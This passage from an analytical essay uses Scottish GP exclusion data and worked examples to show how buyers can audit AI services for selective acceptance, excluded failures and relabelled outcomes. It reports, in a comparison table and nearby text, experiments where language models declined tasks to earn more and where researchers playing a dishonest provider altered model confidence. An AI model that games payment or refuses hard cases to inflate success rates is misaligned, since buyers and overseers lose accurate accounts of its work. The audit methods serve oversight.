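| Asthma: give a flu jab | 70% | 26.6% | 57.5% | 78.3% |

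On the five heart-disease targets, Scottish practices taken together would have passed the upper threshold without excluding anyone. The beta blocker target had the highest exclusion rate of all 65, yet 96% of practices had reached its upper threshold the year before. Many of those exclusions can't have earned the doctors anything, and the likelier reason is clinical, since some patients cannot safely take the drug. On the last two targets, by contrast, exclusions raised the national figure from below the threshold to above it.

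### Did practices with more to gain exclude more?

National averages can't show whether individual practices used exclusions to reach a threshold. Gravelle and colleagues tested this using the fact that excluding a patient who has missed a target earns a practice money only if it is below the upper threshold. If exclusions follow clinical need, two practices with similar patients should exclude similar shares of them, even if only one is below the threshold.

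Comparing the two in the same year would give the wrong answer, because excluding patients is one way to get above the threshold. The economists therefore sorted practices by their results in 2004–05 and compared their exclusions in 2005–06. In outline, their regression was

exclusion rate in year 2 = β₀ + β₁*R* + controls + ε,

where *R* is 1 if the practice reached the upper threshold for that target in year 1, and 0 otherwise. A negative β₁ means that practices with nothing to gain excluded fewer patients. The controls included local illness, deprivation and ethnicity, and the average exclusion rate for each target.

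The data covered 916 Scottish practices and 56,980 combinations of practice and target. In 14,384 of these, about a quarter, the practice had missed the upper threshold in the first year. The average exclusion rate in those cases was 8.55% in the second year. Gravelle and colleagues estimate that it would have been 7.25% if the practices had reached the threshold, so about 15% of the exclusions were a response to the payment rule. (The paper's abstract gives lower figures, 0.87% of patients and 10.9% of exclusions, and doesn't explain the difference.)

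The economists found the same pattern for most targets when they analysed each one separately. Of the 65 estimates, 60 were negative, and 36 of those were statistically significant. The same-year comparison gave the opposite result, as Gravelle and colleagues had expected. Practices above the threshold excluded about one percentage point more.

They also compared targets within the same practice, so that lasting differences between practices, such as poorer patients or a doctor who excludes people freely, would not affect the result. A practice excluded roughly 8% fewer patients from targets it had already reached than from those it had missed. The effect was still clear but only about half the 15% found in the main analysis, and the smaller figure is probably safer to rely on.

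In their published version, *Doctor Behaviour under a Pay for Performance Contract*, Gravelle, Sutton and Ma (2010) conclude that practices "acted on denominators as well as numerators". This is compatible with Doran and colleagues' view that such gaming was rare, because the effect is small. Raising the exclusion rate by 1.3 percentage points in a quarter of cases removes about one extra patient in 300 from a typical target, or half that if the within-practice estimate is right.

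Some features of practices that shouldn't affect what patients need also predicted exclusions. In the 1990s, practices could volunteer to hold a budget for hospital care and drugs and keep any surplus for their patients' benefit. Practices that had volunteered excluded about half a percentage point more of their patients in 2005–06, perhaps because they paid closer attention to money. Practices with fewer nearby competitors also excluded more. Both findings are weaker evidence than the threshold test, because these practices' patients might have differed in ways the census doesn't record.

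Practices could also change *P*, the number of patients they reported as having a disease. Reporting an extra patient lowered a practice's payment if it was below the upper threshold, but raised the payment if it was above, because each point was worth more to practices with more patients who had the disease. Practices that had reached their thresholds in the first year reported about 3.5% more disease in the second, after adjustment for age and sex. When the economists compared diseases within the same practice, the gap shrank to 1.6% and could have been due to chance. An AI vendor that counted the offered cases itself would have similar control over its denominator.

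### Honest ways to produce the same pattern

A practice that misses a target has a reason to recheck its records, and some of the patients it counted as failures may have qualified for exclusion. The scheme was new in 2004–05, so many practices were probably still learning to record exclusions. Such omissions can be common. HealthExec's *AIM: Coronary quality measures in EHRs infrequent, yet ignored* describes an American study in which reviewers read 592 randomly chosen records that software had marked as failures to prescribe a recommended drug. In 74.6% of these, they found either a prescription or a valid exception that the software had missed.

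Greater effort can also lead to more exclusions. Suppose a practice sends three invitations to each of 30 patients who haven't had a flu jab. If 18 come in, the practice has vaccinated 18 more people and can exclude the other 12. A practice already above the threshold has less reason to send invitations, so it can exclude fewer patients for not responding. In both examples, the money changes what doctors do without anyone breaking the rules.

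Clinical need could also produce the pattern if it persists from one year to the next. A practice might have unusually many heart patients who can't take a certain drug. If it failed to record all of them in the first year, it would miss the target and then exclude more patients in the second. The within-practice comparison can't rule this out, because the problem affects only one target. Gravelle and colleagues consider such explanations unlikely because their analysis included many characteristics of patients and practices.

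The test can also understate gaming. A practice that reached the threshold in the first year by improperly excluding patients falls into the comparison group, which supposedly has nothing to gain from exclusions. If it keeps doing so, it raises that group's exclusion rate. This may have happened with flu jabs for asthma patients, where practices that had reached the threshold excluded about 8% more patients the next year than those that had missed it. Differences in how often patients refuse the jab could also explain this gap.

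Gravelle and colleagues had only annual totals for each practice. Dated records of each exclusion would allow a better test of whether practices excluded patients to increase their payments. In the inhaler example, the twelfth exclusion secures full payment. If many practices stopped excluding patients as soon as they reached that threshold, clinical need would be a poor explanation. A rise in exclusions in March, just before the payment year ended, would be weaker evidence, since that is also when patients run out of time to answer a third invitation.

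### The case for exclusions

Without exclusions, a doctor would lose money for sparing a dying patient a pointless cholesterol test or for not prescribing a drug that had already made someone ill. *Effect of social deprivation on blood pressure monitoring and control in England* describes exclusions as an important protection against penalising doctors for things they can't control. Exclusions also reduce the incentive to avoid difficult patients altogether. *The equity dimension in evaluations of the quality and outcomes framework*, a systematic review, presents them as a remedy for this danger but acknowledges that doctors could abuse them to leave out particular groups.

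Earlier British schemes paid doctors for reaching fixed targets in cervical screening and child vaccination, and allowed no exclusions. Doctors could reduce the number of patients counted towards a target only by removing some from the practice's list, which would have left those patients without a family doctor. Gravelle and colleagues mention few documented cases of this. An exclusion does less harm, because the patient keeps the doctor and can still get the treatment, but the doctor no longer earns anything extra for providing it.

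Most doctors also did more than the payments required. Practices above the upper threshold in 2005–06 could have treated 11.8% fewer patients without losing any of this income. Gravelle and colleagues take this as a sign that doctors care about their patients as well as their earnings.

It is harder to tell from the characteristics of excluded patients whether the exclusions were justified. *The impact of primary care funding on health inequalities* (2025), a review of earlier reviews, reports that excluded patients were slightly older and poorer, had more illnesses, and were more likely to die in the following year. These differences would appear whether doctors excluded only the terminally ill and the very frail or excluded whoever was hardest to treat.

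The reasons doctors recorded for excluding patients help a little in detecting misuse. *Exempting dissenting patients from pay for performance schemes* (Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2012) examined 37 indicators at 8,229 English practices in 2008–09. The median exclusion rate was 2.7% for all reasons and 0.44% for refusing investigation or treatment. An outsider would struggle to verify a refusal, but the low rate means doctors were not using refusals as an excuse on a large scale. Exclusions still added £30.8 million to the cost of the scheme.

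The upper thresholds also protected doctors, since no target required them to treat every patient. With a threshold of 50% and 27.6% of patients excluded, a practice could earn full payment for beta blockers by treating 36% of its heart patients. Fleetcroft, Steel and colleagues (2008), in *"Mind the gap!"*, argue that once doctors have excluded everyone unsuitable, there is no reason for an upper threshold below 100%. Raising the threshold to 100% would reward practices for treating more people. However, every remaining failure would then cost money, which would give a financial reason to exclude more patients to practices that now have none. It would also remove the comparison group for the threshold test.

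### Exclusions in an AI contract

A contract for an AI service may also need exclusions, such as for conversations where the customer never asks a question or cases that arrive while the buyer's systems are down. Unlike risk adjustment, an exclusion removes the case from the calculation, so the buyer needs a log of every exclusion that records the reason, the time, and who or what made the decision. Fin's new dashboards provide part of this by listing excluded conversations by cause.

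Some reasons for excluding a case are much easier to check than others. A transcript shows whether a customer asked a question, but a label such as "outside the agent's competence" could fit almost any failure. Where possible, the vendor should record the exclusion before anyone knows the outcome. Exclusions should also apply to successes as well as failures. Suppose a service resolves 700 of 1,000 conversations, and the contract excludes those in languages the agent doesn't support. If there are 50 of these and the agent resolved 20, the correct rate is 680 out of 950, or 71.6%. Removing only the 30 failures would give 700 out of 970, or 72.2%.

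The buyer can then test the exclusions against the payment schedule, but only if the schedule has a threshold. It has one if the fee rises in tiers, the vendor guarantees a result, or the contract sets a minimum success rate. Under a flat fee of 99 cents per success, the vendor earns the same for the next success whether its success rate is 50% or 90%, so it earns nothing by removing a failure from the rate.

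For example, suppose a vendor charges $1 per success and refunds 10% of the monthly bill if the success rate falls below 70%. With 690 successes in 1,000 cases, it owes a refund of $69. Excluding 15 failures raises the rate to 70.05% and saves the vendor the whole refund, but excluding more saves nothing further. If a customer's rate is already 75%, excluding failures saves nothing. An auditor with data from many customers could check whether the vendor excluded more cases for customers whose success rates had been below the guarantee the month before. Gravelle and colleagues made a similar comparison among Scottish practices.

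A buyer with several similar queues of cases could improve on the Scottish test by setting the guarantee at random, say at 65% for half the queues and 75% for the other half. The need for exclusions wouldn't depend on which guarantee a queue got. If the vendor excluded more cases under the 75% guarantee, and the gap was too large to be chance, the payment rule would be the cause. The vendor might still have been looking honestly for valid exclusions it had missed, so someone would have to read the cases.

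*Practice size, caseload, deprivation and quality of care* reports that, under the British scheme, practices with unusually high or low exclusion rates needed their data verified. But a gap as small as the one Gravelle and colleagues found would hardly have made a practice stand out, so looking for unusually high totals is not enough.

Reviewing a sample by hand can work. In the American study that HealthExec describes, reviewers agreed with 92.6% of the exceptions that software had reported in 538 randomly chosen records. *AIM: Medical exceptions appropriate 94% of the time*, in Cardiovascular Business, reports a similar result from a single centre, where a panel of doctors reviewed 650 exceptions that their colleagues had entered. Those colleagues were explaining why they had overridden on-screen reminders, so the share judged appropriate might be lower where each exception earns money.

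A buyer of AI services should sample more heavily from exclusions that helped the vendor reach a threshold, without telling the reviewers which ones those were. If reviewers reject 15 of 100 exclusions that earned the vendor money and 5 of 100 that didn't, the difference is unlikely to be chance, and ordinary carelessness should have affected both groups equally. The buyer should also include some cases that the vendor counted as failures, because honest mistakes can lower a success rate too.

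## A worked audit and the conditions for a reliable verdict

Suppose the buyer in the opening 1,000-case example paid a flat monthly fee until the end of June and has paid $1 per success since 1 July. In June the service attempted all 1,000 cases and succeeded in 700. In July it attempted 700 cases and succeeded in 580, so its reported success rate rose from 70% to 83%. The buyer wants to know whether the service has improved.

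### What accepted cases can show

At least two very different Julys would produce these figures.

| | Easy cases attempted | Easy successes | Hard cases attempted | Hard successes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The service refuses 300 hard cases | 600 | 540 | 100 | 40 | 580 of 700 |
| A better service has only 700 customers | 420 | 399 | 280 | 181 | 580 of 700 |

In the first row, the work is exactly as good as it was in June. In the second, 300 fewer customers wrote in, the mix of easy and hard cases stayed the same, and the service succeeded in 95% of the easy cases and 65% of the hard ones.

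If the buyer's records begin at acceptance and contain only outcomes, they are identical for the two rows. Any statistical test of those records would therefore raise an alarm about selective acceptance as often in the first July as in the second. The rise is far too large to be chance (*z* is about 6), but that is true in both rows.

Ten times as much data would show 5,800 successes in 7,000 attempts, again in both rows. The buyer has an identification problem, which remains however large the sample gets. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) distinguishes such problems from statistical imprecision, which shrinks as a sample grows.

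A topic label on each accepted case would help a little. The buyer would see that easy cases had risen from 60% to 86% of those accepted, which would rule out the second row. But the same shift would appear if customers had brought 600 easy cases and 100 hard ones in July and the service had accepted them all.

### Adding the refused cases

Suppose the buyer now finds in its own help-desk log that 1,000 customers wrote in July, as in June. Coverage was therefore 70%, and the overall success rate fell to 58%. That figure counts every refused case as a failure, though the service never attempted those cases. To compare the quality of the work in the two months, the buyer needs the success rate that July would have had if the service had attempted everything:

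P(success) = P(success | accepted) × coverage + P(success | refused) × (1 − coverage).

The buyer knows every term except the chance of success in the refused cases, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The rate is 58% (580 out of 1,000) if the service would have failed in all 300 refused cases, and 88% (880 out of 1,000) if it would have succeeded in all of them. These are Manski's worst-case bounds, and the gap between them always equals the share of cases with no outcome, here 30%. A bigger sample doesn't narrow the gap, because it also includes more refused cases.

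The old rate of 70% lies inside the bounds, so the work may have improved, worsened or stayed the same. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls a quantity partially identified when the distribution of the observed data is compatible with several values of it. The textbook adds that worst-case bounds on an effect are often of little practical interest because they include zero, as the bounds on the change do here.

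The same difficulty arises wherever a decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recounts Manski's 1989 example of a researcher who wants to know how many homeless people have a home six months later but loses track of some of them. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D’Amour (2025) describes meeting the problem while advising a small-loans company, which knew whether its borrowers had repaid but could not know whether rejected applicants would have.

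The service has improved only if it would have succeeded in more than 120 of the 300 refused cases, or 40%. Researchers often assume that missing cases resemble the observed ones, which would give a July rate of 83%. Manski considers this assumption rarely credible in non-experimental data. It is especially doubtful here because the provider had a financial reason to refuse the cases that were least likely to succeed. A more cautious assumption is that the refused cases were no easier than the accepted ones. This lowers the upper bound to 83%, but 70% is still well within the bounds.

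Different acceptance rules can narrow the bounds further. Suppose the buyer sends customers at random to one of two queues of 1,000 cases each, and the same agent handles both. The first queue produces the July figures. The second queue's rule accepts all 400 hard cases and half of the easy ones, and the agent succeeds in 430 of those 700 attempts.

| | Successes | Failures | Refused | Lower bound | Upper bound |
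|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First queue | 580 | 120 | 300 | 58% | 88% |
| Second queue | 430 | 270 | 300 | 43% | 73% |
| Both together | | | | 58% | 73% |

The two groups of customers are alike on average, so the true rate must lie within both intervals, apart from sampling error. The first queue gives the lower bound and the second gives the upper bound. D'Amour describes how Ben-Michael and colleagues similarly combine the two arms of a randomized trial, taking the recorded successes from one arm and the recorded failures from the other when that gives the tightest bounds.

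High coverage is the most direct way to get useful bounds. If the service had accepted 95% of cases with a reported rate of 83%, the bounds would be 79% and 84%, and the buyer could be sure the service had improved, apart from sampling error. At a coverage of 70%, even a perfect record on accepted cases would raise the lower bound only to 70%.

A buyer might therefore set a minimum for coverage, but the minimum has to be a share of the cases offered. From 2008, Delaware rewarded its only detoxification provider for keeping its unit at least 90% full and for moving frequent patients on to further treatment. Carlo and colleagues report no evidence of selection under that contract. But a unit can be 90% full and still turn away the patients who are hardest to treat if enough people want a place.

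### Adding difficulty grades

Suppose someone outside the provider grades every case as easy or hard from the customer's first message, before the service decides whether to accept it. The buyer can then calculate coverage and success separately for each grade.

| | June coverage | July coverage | June success | July success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (600 offered each month) | 100% | 100% | 540 of 600 (90%) | 540 of 600 (90%) |
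| Hard (400 offered each month) | 100% | 25% | 160 of 400 (40%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |

Direct standardisation combines the success rates using a fixed case mix instead of the mix that the service happened to accept. If *w* is a grade's share of the fixed mix and *s* is the success rate on accepted cases of that grade,

standardised rate = *w*(easy) × *s*(easy) + *w*(hard) × *s*(hard).

With June's mix of 60% easy and 40% hard cases, July's success rate is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 40% = 70%, so the apparent 13-point gain disappears. If the service had instead improved in July and had 700 customers, the standardised rate would still be 83%, because the success rate would have risen in both grades.

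Standardisation gives a single figure because it assumes that, within each grade, the refused cases would have gone as well as the accepted ones. Without any such assumption, the success rate over all 400 hard cases in July could be anything from 10%, if the service would have failed in all 300 refused cases, to 85%, if it would have succeeded in all of them. Combining that range with the easy cases gives 58% to 88% overall, the same bounds as before.

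Standardising also makes the July rate less precise, because the result for hard cases carries 40% of the weight but comes from only 100 attempts. The margin of error is about 4 points, compared with 3 for the reported rate. If the service had refused every hard case, the buyer would have had no July success rate for that group and could not have standardised.

### When the grades are wrong

Suppose the grader mislabels the same percentage of easy and hard cases, but the service correctly identifies the difficulty of each one. As before, the service accepts all the truly easy cases and a quarter of the truly hard ones.

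| Cases with the wrong grade | Coverage of cases graded easy | Coverage of cases graded hard | Standardised July rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 25% | 70% |
| 5% | 97% | 30% | 74% |
| 10% | 95% | 36% | 77% |
| 20% | 89% | 45% | 80% |
| 50% (random grades) | 70% | 70% | 83% |

When 20% of the grades are wrong, more than three-quarters of the false gain remains. The service keeps the easy cases that the grader mistook for hard and refuses most of the truly hard ones, so its success rate on cases graded hard rises from 54% to 70% even though its work is no better. Coverage is less sensitive to grading errors. The service accepts 45% of the cases graded hard and 89% of those graded easy, so the difference is still clear.

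Grading errors cause this bias only when the service has information about difficulty that the grader lacks. If the service refused cases based on the same faulty grades, standardisation would still give 70% on average, because accepted and refused cases with the same grade would be equally difficult on average. More capable models may have a larger advantage over the grader. In tests by Barkan and colleagues, the more capable Claude models tended to be better at ranking tasks by their chance of success, though GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

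Correcting for some characteristics can also push selection towards those the correction leaves out. Under Medicare Advantage, the US government pays private insurers to cover older Americans and adjusts the payments for patients' recorded characteristics. *How Does Risk Selection Respond to Risk Adjustment?* (2011) found that insurers selected less on the characteristics in the payment formula and more on those outside it.

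A provider that assigns the difficulty grades can change them. If it marks 100 of July's easy cases as hard, its success rate on "hard" cases becomes 130 out of 200, or 65%. The standardised rate rises to 80%, and coverage of "hard" cases to 40%. The buyer's correction would then miss most of the selection it was meant to detect.

### Random audits

With a random audit, the buyer doesn't have to guess how refused cases would have gone. The buyer could, for instance, choose 100 of the 300 refused cases at random and require the service to attempt them. If it succeeds in 40, the estimate for all 1,000 cases is 580 + 0.4 × 300 = 700, or 70%, with a margin of error of about 3 points. Choosing 100 cases at random from all 1,000 would also work, but the margin would be about 9 points, because the buyer would have learned the results of most of those cases anyway.

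Forced attempts at hard cases bring in 40 cents each on average and cost the provider 50, so it loses $10 on 100 of them. The buyer could cover this loss with a flat supplement of 10 cents per forced case and leave the $1 fee for success unchanged. Paying $1.25 per success would also cover it, but would give the provider a stronger reason to work on audited cases than on ordinary ones. The 60 or so customers whose cases fail also have to wait before a member of staff takes over.

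The estimate is reliable only if the service treats audited cases like ordinary ones. D'Amour describes a similar "single-blind" assumption, that an outcome depends on the decision and not on how someone reached it. A forced attempt right after a refusal reveals the audit to the service, which might then do the minimum so that its refusal looks justified. If it succeeds in only 20% of the audited cases, the buyer's estimate falls to 64% and the work seems to have got worse. If the provider instead runs its best model on them and succeeds in 60%, the estimate rises to 76% and the work seems to have improved when it hasn't. Where a separate filter decides which cases to accept, the buyer can reduce this risk by having forced cases sent to the agent unmarked.

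Running the agent unpaid on cases it refused does not affect customers, because staff handle each case as usual and nobody sends the agent's answer. AI systems suit this method because, as D'Amour points out, they can process past cases again, whereas a loan officer cannot decide an old application afresh. If each attempt costs 50 cents and a reviewer earning $30 an hour needs five minutes to judge the answer, 100 cases cost $300.

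In these unpaid runs, the reviewer sees only a draft, not what the customer would have done with it, and the agent can't ask the customer a question or issue a refund. The buyer can measure the resulting error by running some accepted cases the same way. If reviewers pass 80% of the drafts for cases where the live agent succeeded 90% of the time, the unpaid runs probably understate success on refused cases too. The provider also has to run the model and instructions it used in July, since a newer version's results wouldn't show how the July agent would have handled the refused cases.

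A third kind of audit uses fixed reference cases, such as old conversations with new names and order numbers, which the buyer sends in as if they came from customers. Sending the same set in June and July keeps the case mix constant and shows the buyer which cases the service refuses and how it handles the rest. But old cases may not resemble new ones, and the provider may learn the answers. Replacing part of the set each month limits both problems, though it leaves fewer cases for exact comparison.

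Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, propose a related method for paying people who check an AI system's work. If pay depends only on observed accuracy, the payment needed to keep checkers careful grows without limit as the AI's errors become rarer. They therefore suggest planting "sentinel" tasks on which the AI is wrong and paying a bonus for each one that a checker gets right. In the simplest version of the model, a checker's effort equals the share of planted tasks times the bonus, however accurate the AI is. The planted errors can be invented or taken from past errors that people have already corrected. Past errors look more natural but are limited in number. With either kind, the buyer has to ask whether checkers can recognize the planted tasks.

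An audit can deter false refusals as well as measure their effect. Suppose a contract lets the provider refuse any case that needs a system the agent can't use. A false excuse saves the provider 10 cents on a hard case. If an audit exposes the excuse, the provider loses that saving and pays a fine of 90 cents, so lying stops being profitable once the buyer audits one refusal in ten. *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik, 2021) proves that when a fixed threshold decides who benefits, the best policy is to audit all suspicious reports with equal probability. If the buyer checked some excuses less often than others, a dishonest provider would use those.

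The buyer could get the same deterrent effect by auditing one refusal in 100 and raising the fine to $9.90. But an honest provider would then pay eleven times as much when an auditor wrongly faults it. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) finds that an organization that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers severe penalties and few checks, while a planner who counts that harm prefers the reverse. In the paper's model, the best level of auditing is the one that just deters gaming. A buyer who also wants to measure quality may need more, because three audits out of 300 refusals provide almost no information about the success rate.

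### How many cases an audit needs

Power is the chance that a test detects a real change of a given size. With 80% power and a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of cases needed in each period is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

For a rise from 70% to 75%, this gives 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.1875) / 0.0025, or about 1,250 cases per period. The buyer in the example has only 1,000 a month and would miss such an improvement nearly 30% of the time, even if the service attempted every case. Detecting a rise from 70% to 83% requires about 165 cases per period, while detecting a rise to 72.5% requires more than 5,000.

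Detecting selection usually takes far fewer cases than detecting a small change in quality. A buyer needs about 200 hard cases per period to notice that coverage of hard cases has dropped from 90% to 80%. The log already records which cases the service refused, so nobody has to judge outcomes.

These figures assume that the auditor tests once. An auditor who runs 12 independent monthly tests on an unchanged service has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. Dividing the 5% significance level by 12 keeps that chance below 5%, but raises the number of cases needed to detect the five-point rise to about 2,200 per period. The auditor could instead choose a single test date in advance, or use a cumulative sum chart, which allows constant checking.

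Like the two-proportion test described earlier, the formula treats cases as independent. If each customer sends five cases and the outcomes for a single customer have a correlation of 0.2, the buyer needs 1.8 times as many cases, or about 2,250 per period. Sampling one case at random from each customer avoids this increase, if there are enough customers.

### The human and AI cases compared

The table sets the seven main examples side by side.

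| Example | Who could select | What was rewarded | Data kept | Method | Finding | Rival explanation that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-service agents | Buyer, vendor or agent | Resolved conversations | Mostly averages that vendors publish | No published test | No public evidence of selection | Not applicable without a test |
| Language models offered contracts (Barkan and colleagues) | The model | $1 for success, −$1 for failure | Every offer, and whether the model could do each task | Experiment | Some models declined more often and earned more | They followed an instruction to decline when unsure |
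| Models with lowered confidence | Researchers playing a dishonest provider | Nothing | Reference cases with known answers | Calibration audit | Clear gaps between confidence and accuracy in the targeted cases | Ordinary miscalibration |
| Addiction treatment in Maine (Shen) | Treatment programmes | Results that affected future funding | Client records from before and after, including Medicaid clients | Difference-in-differences | Fewer of the most severe clients | Referral to better-suited care, or different trends |
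| Job training in Texas | Caseworkers | Jobs and wages of trainees | Applicants and those accepted | Comparison of the two groups | Caseworkers favoured people with poor prospects | Selection might have differed without the rewards |
| Heart surgeons (Dranove and colleagues) | Surgeons | Low published death rates | All Medicare heart-attack patients | Difference-in-differences | Healthier patients had surgery | Other changes in heart care in the two states |
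| Family doctors in Scotland | Doctors | Share of patients who met a target | Yearly exclusions by practice and target | Comparison of practices above and below the payment threshold | Slightly more exclusions where they paid | Late recording of valid exclusions |

In their experiments on AI models, Barkan and colleagues knew whether a model could do the tasks it declined, but they never varied the reward. The reward did change in the studies of human services, in Maine and among heart surgeons, but nobody could observe how a particular patient would have fared with the treatment a provider refused. A buyer of AI services could get both kinds of evidence by changing the payment for a random half of its queues and auditing refusals in all of them.

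### Conditions for a reliable verdict

A buyer needs six things before it can trust a verdict about selective acceptance.

| Condition | What goes wrong if it fails |
|---|---|
| The buyer logs every offered case | Refused cases vanish, and selection looks like better work or lower demand |
| Someone independent grades difficulty before acceptance | The correction misses hidden selection, or the provider manipulates it |
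| The definition of success stays the same | Relabelled failures look like better work |
| The buyer knows when the incentive changed | Selection contaminates the earlier period, or another event gets the blame |
| There is a comparison group or a random audit | An upgrade or a seasonal shift looks like an effect of the contract, or the buyer has to guess how refused cases would have gone |
| There are enough independent cases | The test misses a real change, or one bad week looks like a trend |

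The audit should divide "before" from "after" at the date when the provider could first respond to the new terms, which may be earlier than the start of the contract. Suppose the provider learned of the terms in mid-June and began refusing hard cases then. Coverage of hard cases in June would average about 63% instead of 100%, so the drop to 25% in July would look about half as large as it was. An interrupted time series that places the break on 1 July would also wrongly treat late June as unaffected by the new terms.

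For the definition of success, the buyer should have at least one measure that the provider can't influence. Lu's method for separating real improvement from altered reporting in Maine requires such a measure, though it need not be perfect. The method is based on how that measure and the results that providers report move together. A buyer of AI services could record whether the same customer asks for a refund or writes again within 30 days. If reported successes rise among similar cases but repeat requests don't fall, someone should read the transcripts.

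A buyer needs both a random audit and a comparison group to conclude that the new contract improved the work. The audit estimates how well the service would do if it attempted every case, so the buyer can tell whether the work has improved, but not why. With a comparison group on the old contract, the buyer can separate the effect of the contract from that of a model upgrade, as described earlier. But if the buyer compares only success rates on accepted cases, selection under the new contract will look like an extra improvement.

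### Selection and intent

Suppose all six conditions hold. Coverage of hard cases fell from 100% to 25% in July, customers on the old contract saw no change, and the audit shows that the service would have succeeded in 40% of the refused cases. This is strong evidence that the new payment caused the selection, but it doesn't show that anyone intended it. A manager may have set a cut-off at the break-even point, an automated test may have kept whichever routing rule earned more, or training may have taught the model to avoid failures.

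Changing the fee could strengthen the case that money is the cause. At $1.50 per success, a hard case brings in 60 cents on average and costs 50, so the provider gains by accepting it. If the buyer offers this fee for a random half of its hard cases and coverage recovers only in that half, the payment is clearly causing the refusals. But software that maximizes profit would respond the same way even if nobody at the company had thought about hard cases, so evidence of intent has to come from other sources, such as dated changes to the filter, internal messages, or a manager who knew what a new rule would do and approved it.

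A statistical alarm is also weaker evidence against a particular vendor than its 5% false positive rate suggests. Suppose 10 of 100 vendors select easy cases, and a buyer tests all 100 with 80% power. The test will flag about eight of those ten and four or five of the other 90, so more than a third of the flagged vendors will not have selected easy cases. The buyer should repeat the test on new cases before accusing anyone.

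Even proven selection may do no harm if staff can solve the refused cases more cheaply.

A buyer can write the contract so that the provider's reason for refusing cases doesn't matter. For example, the contract can require the provider to attempt at least 90% of the cases that an independent grader calls hard, and the buyer can enforce this from its own log. The contract also has to define an attempt, or the provider could accept a hard case and hand it over after one reply.
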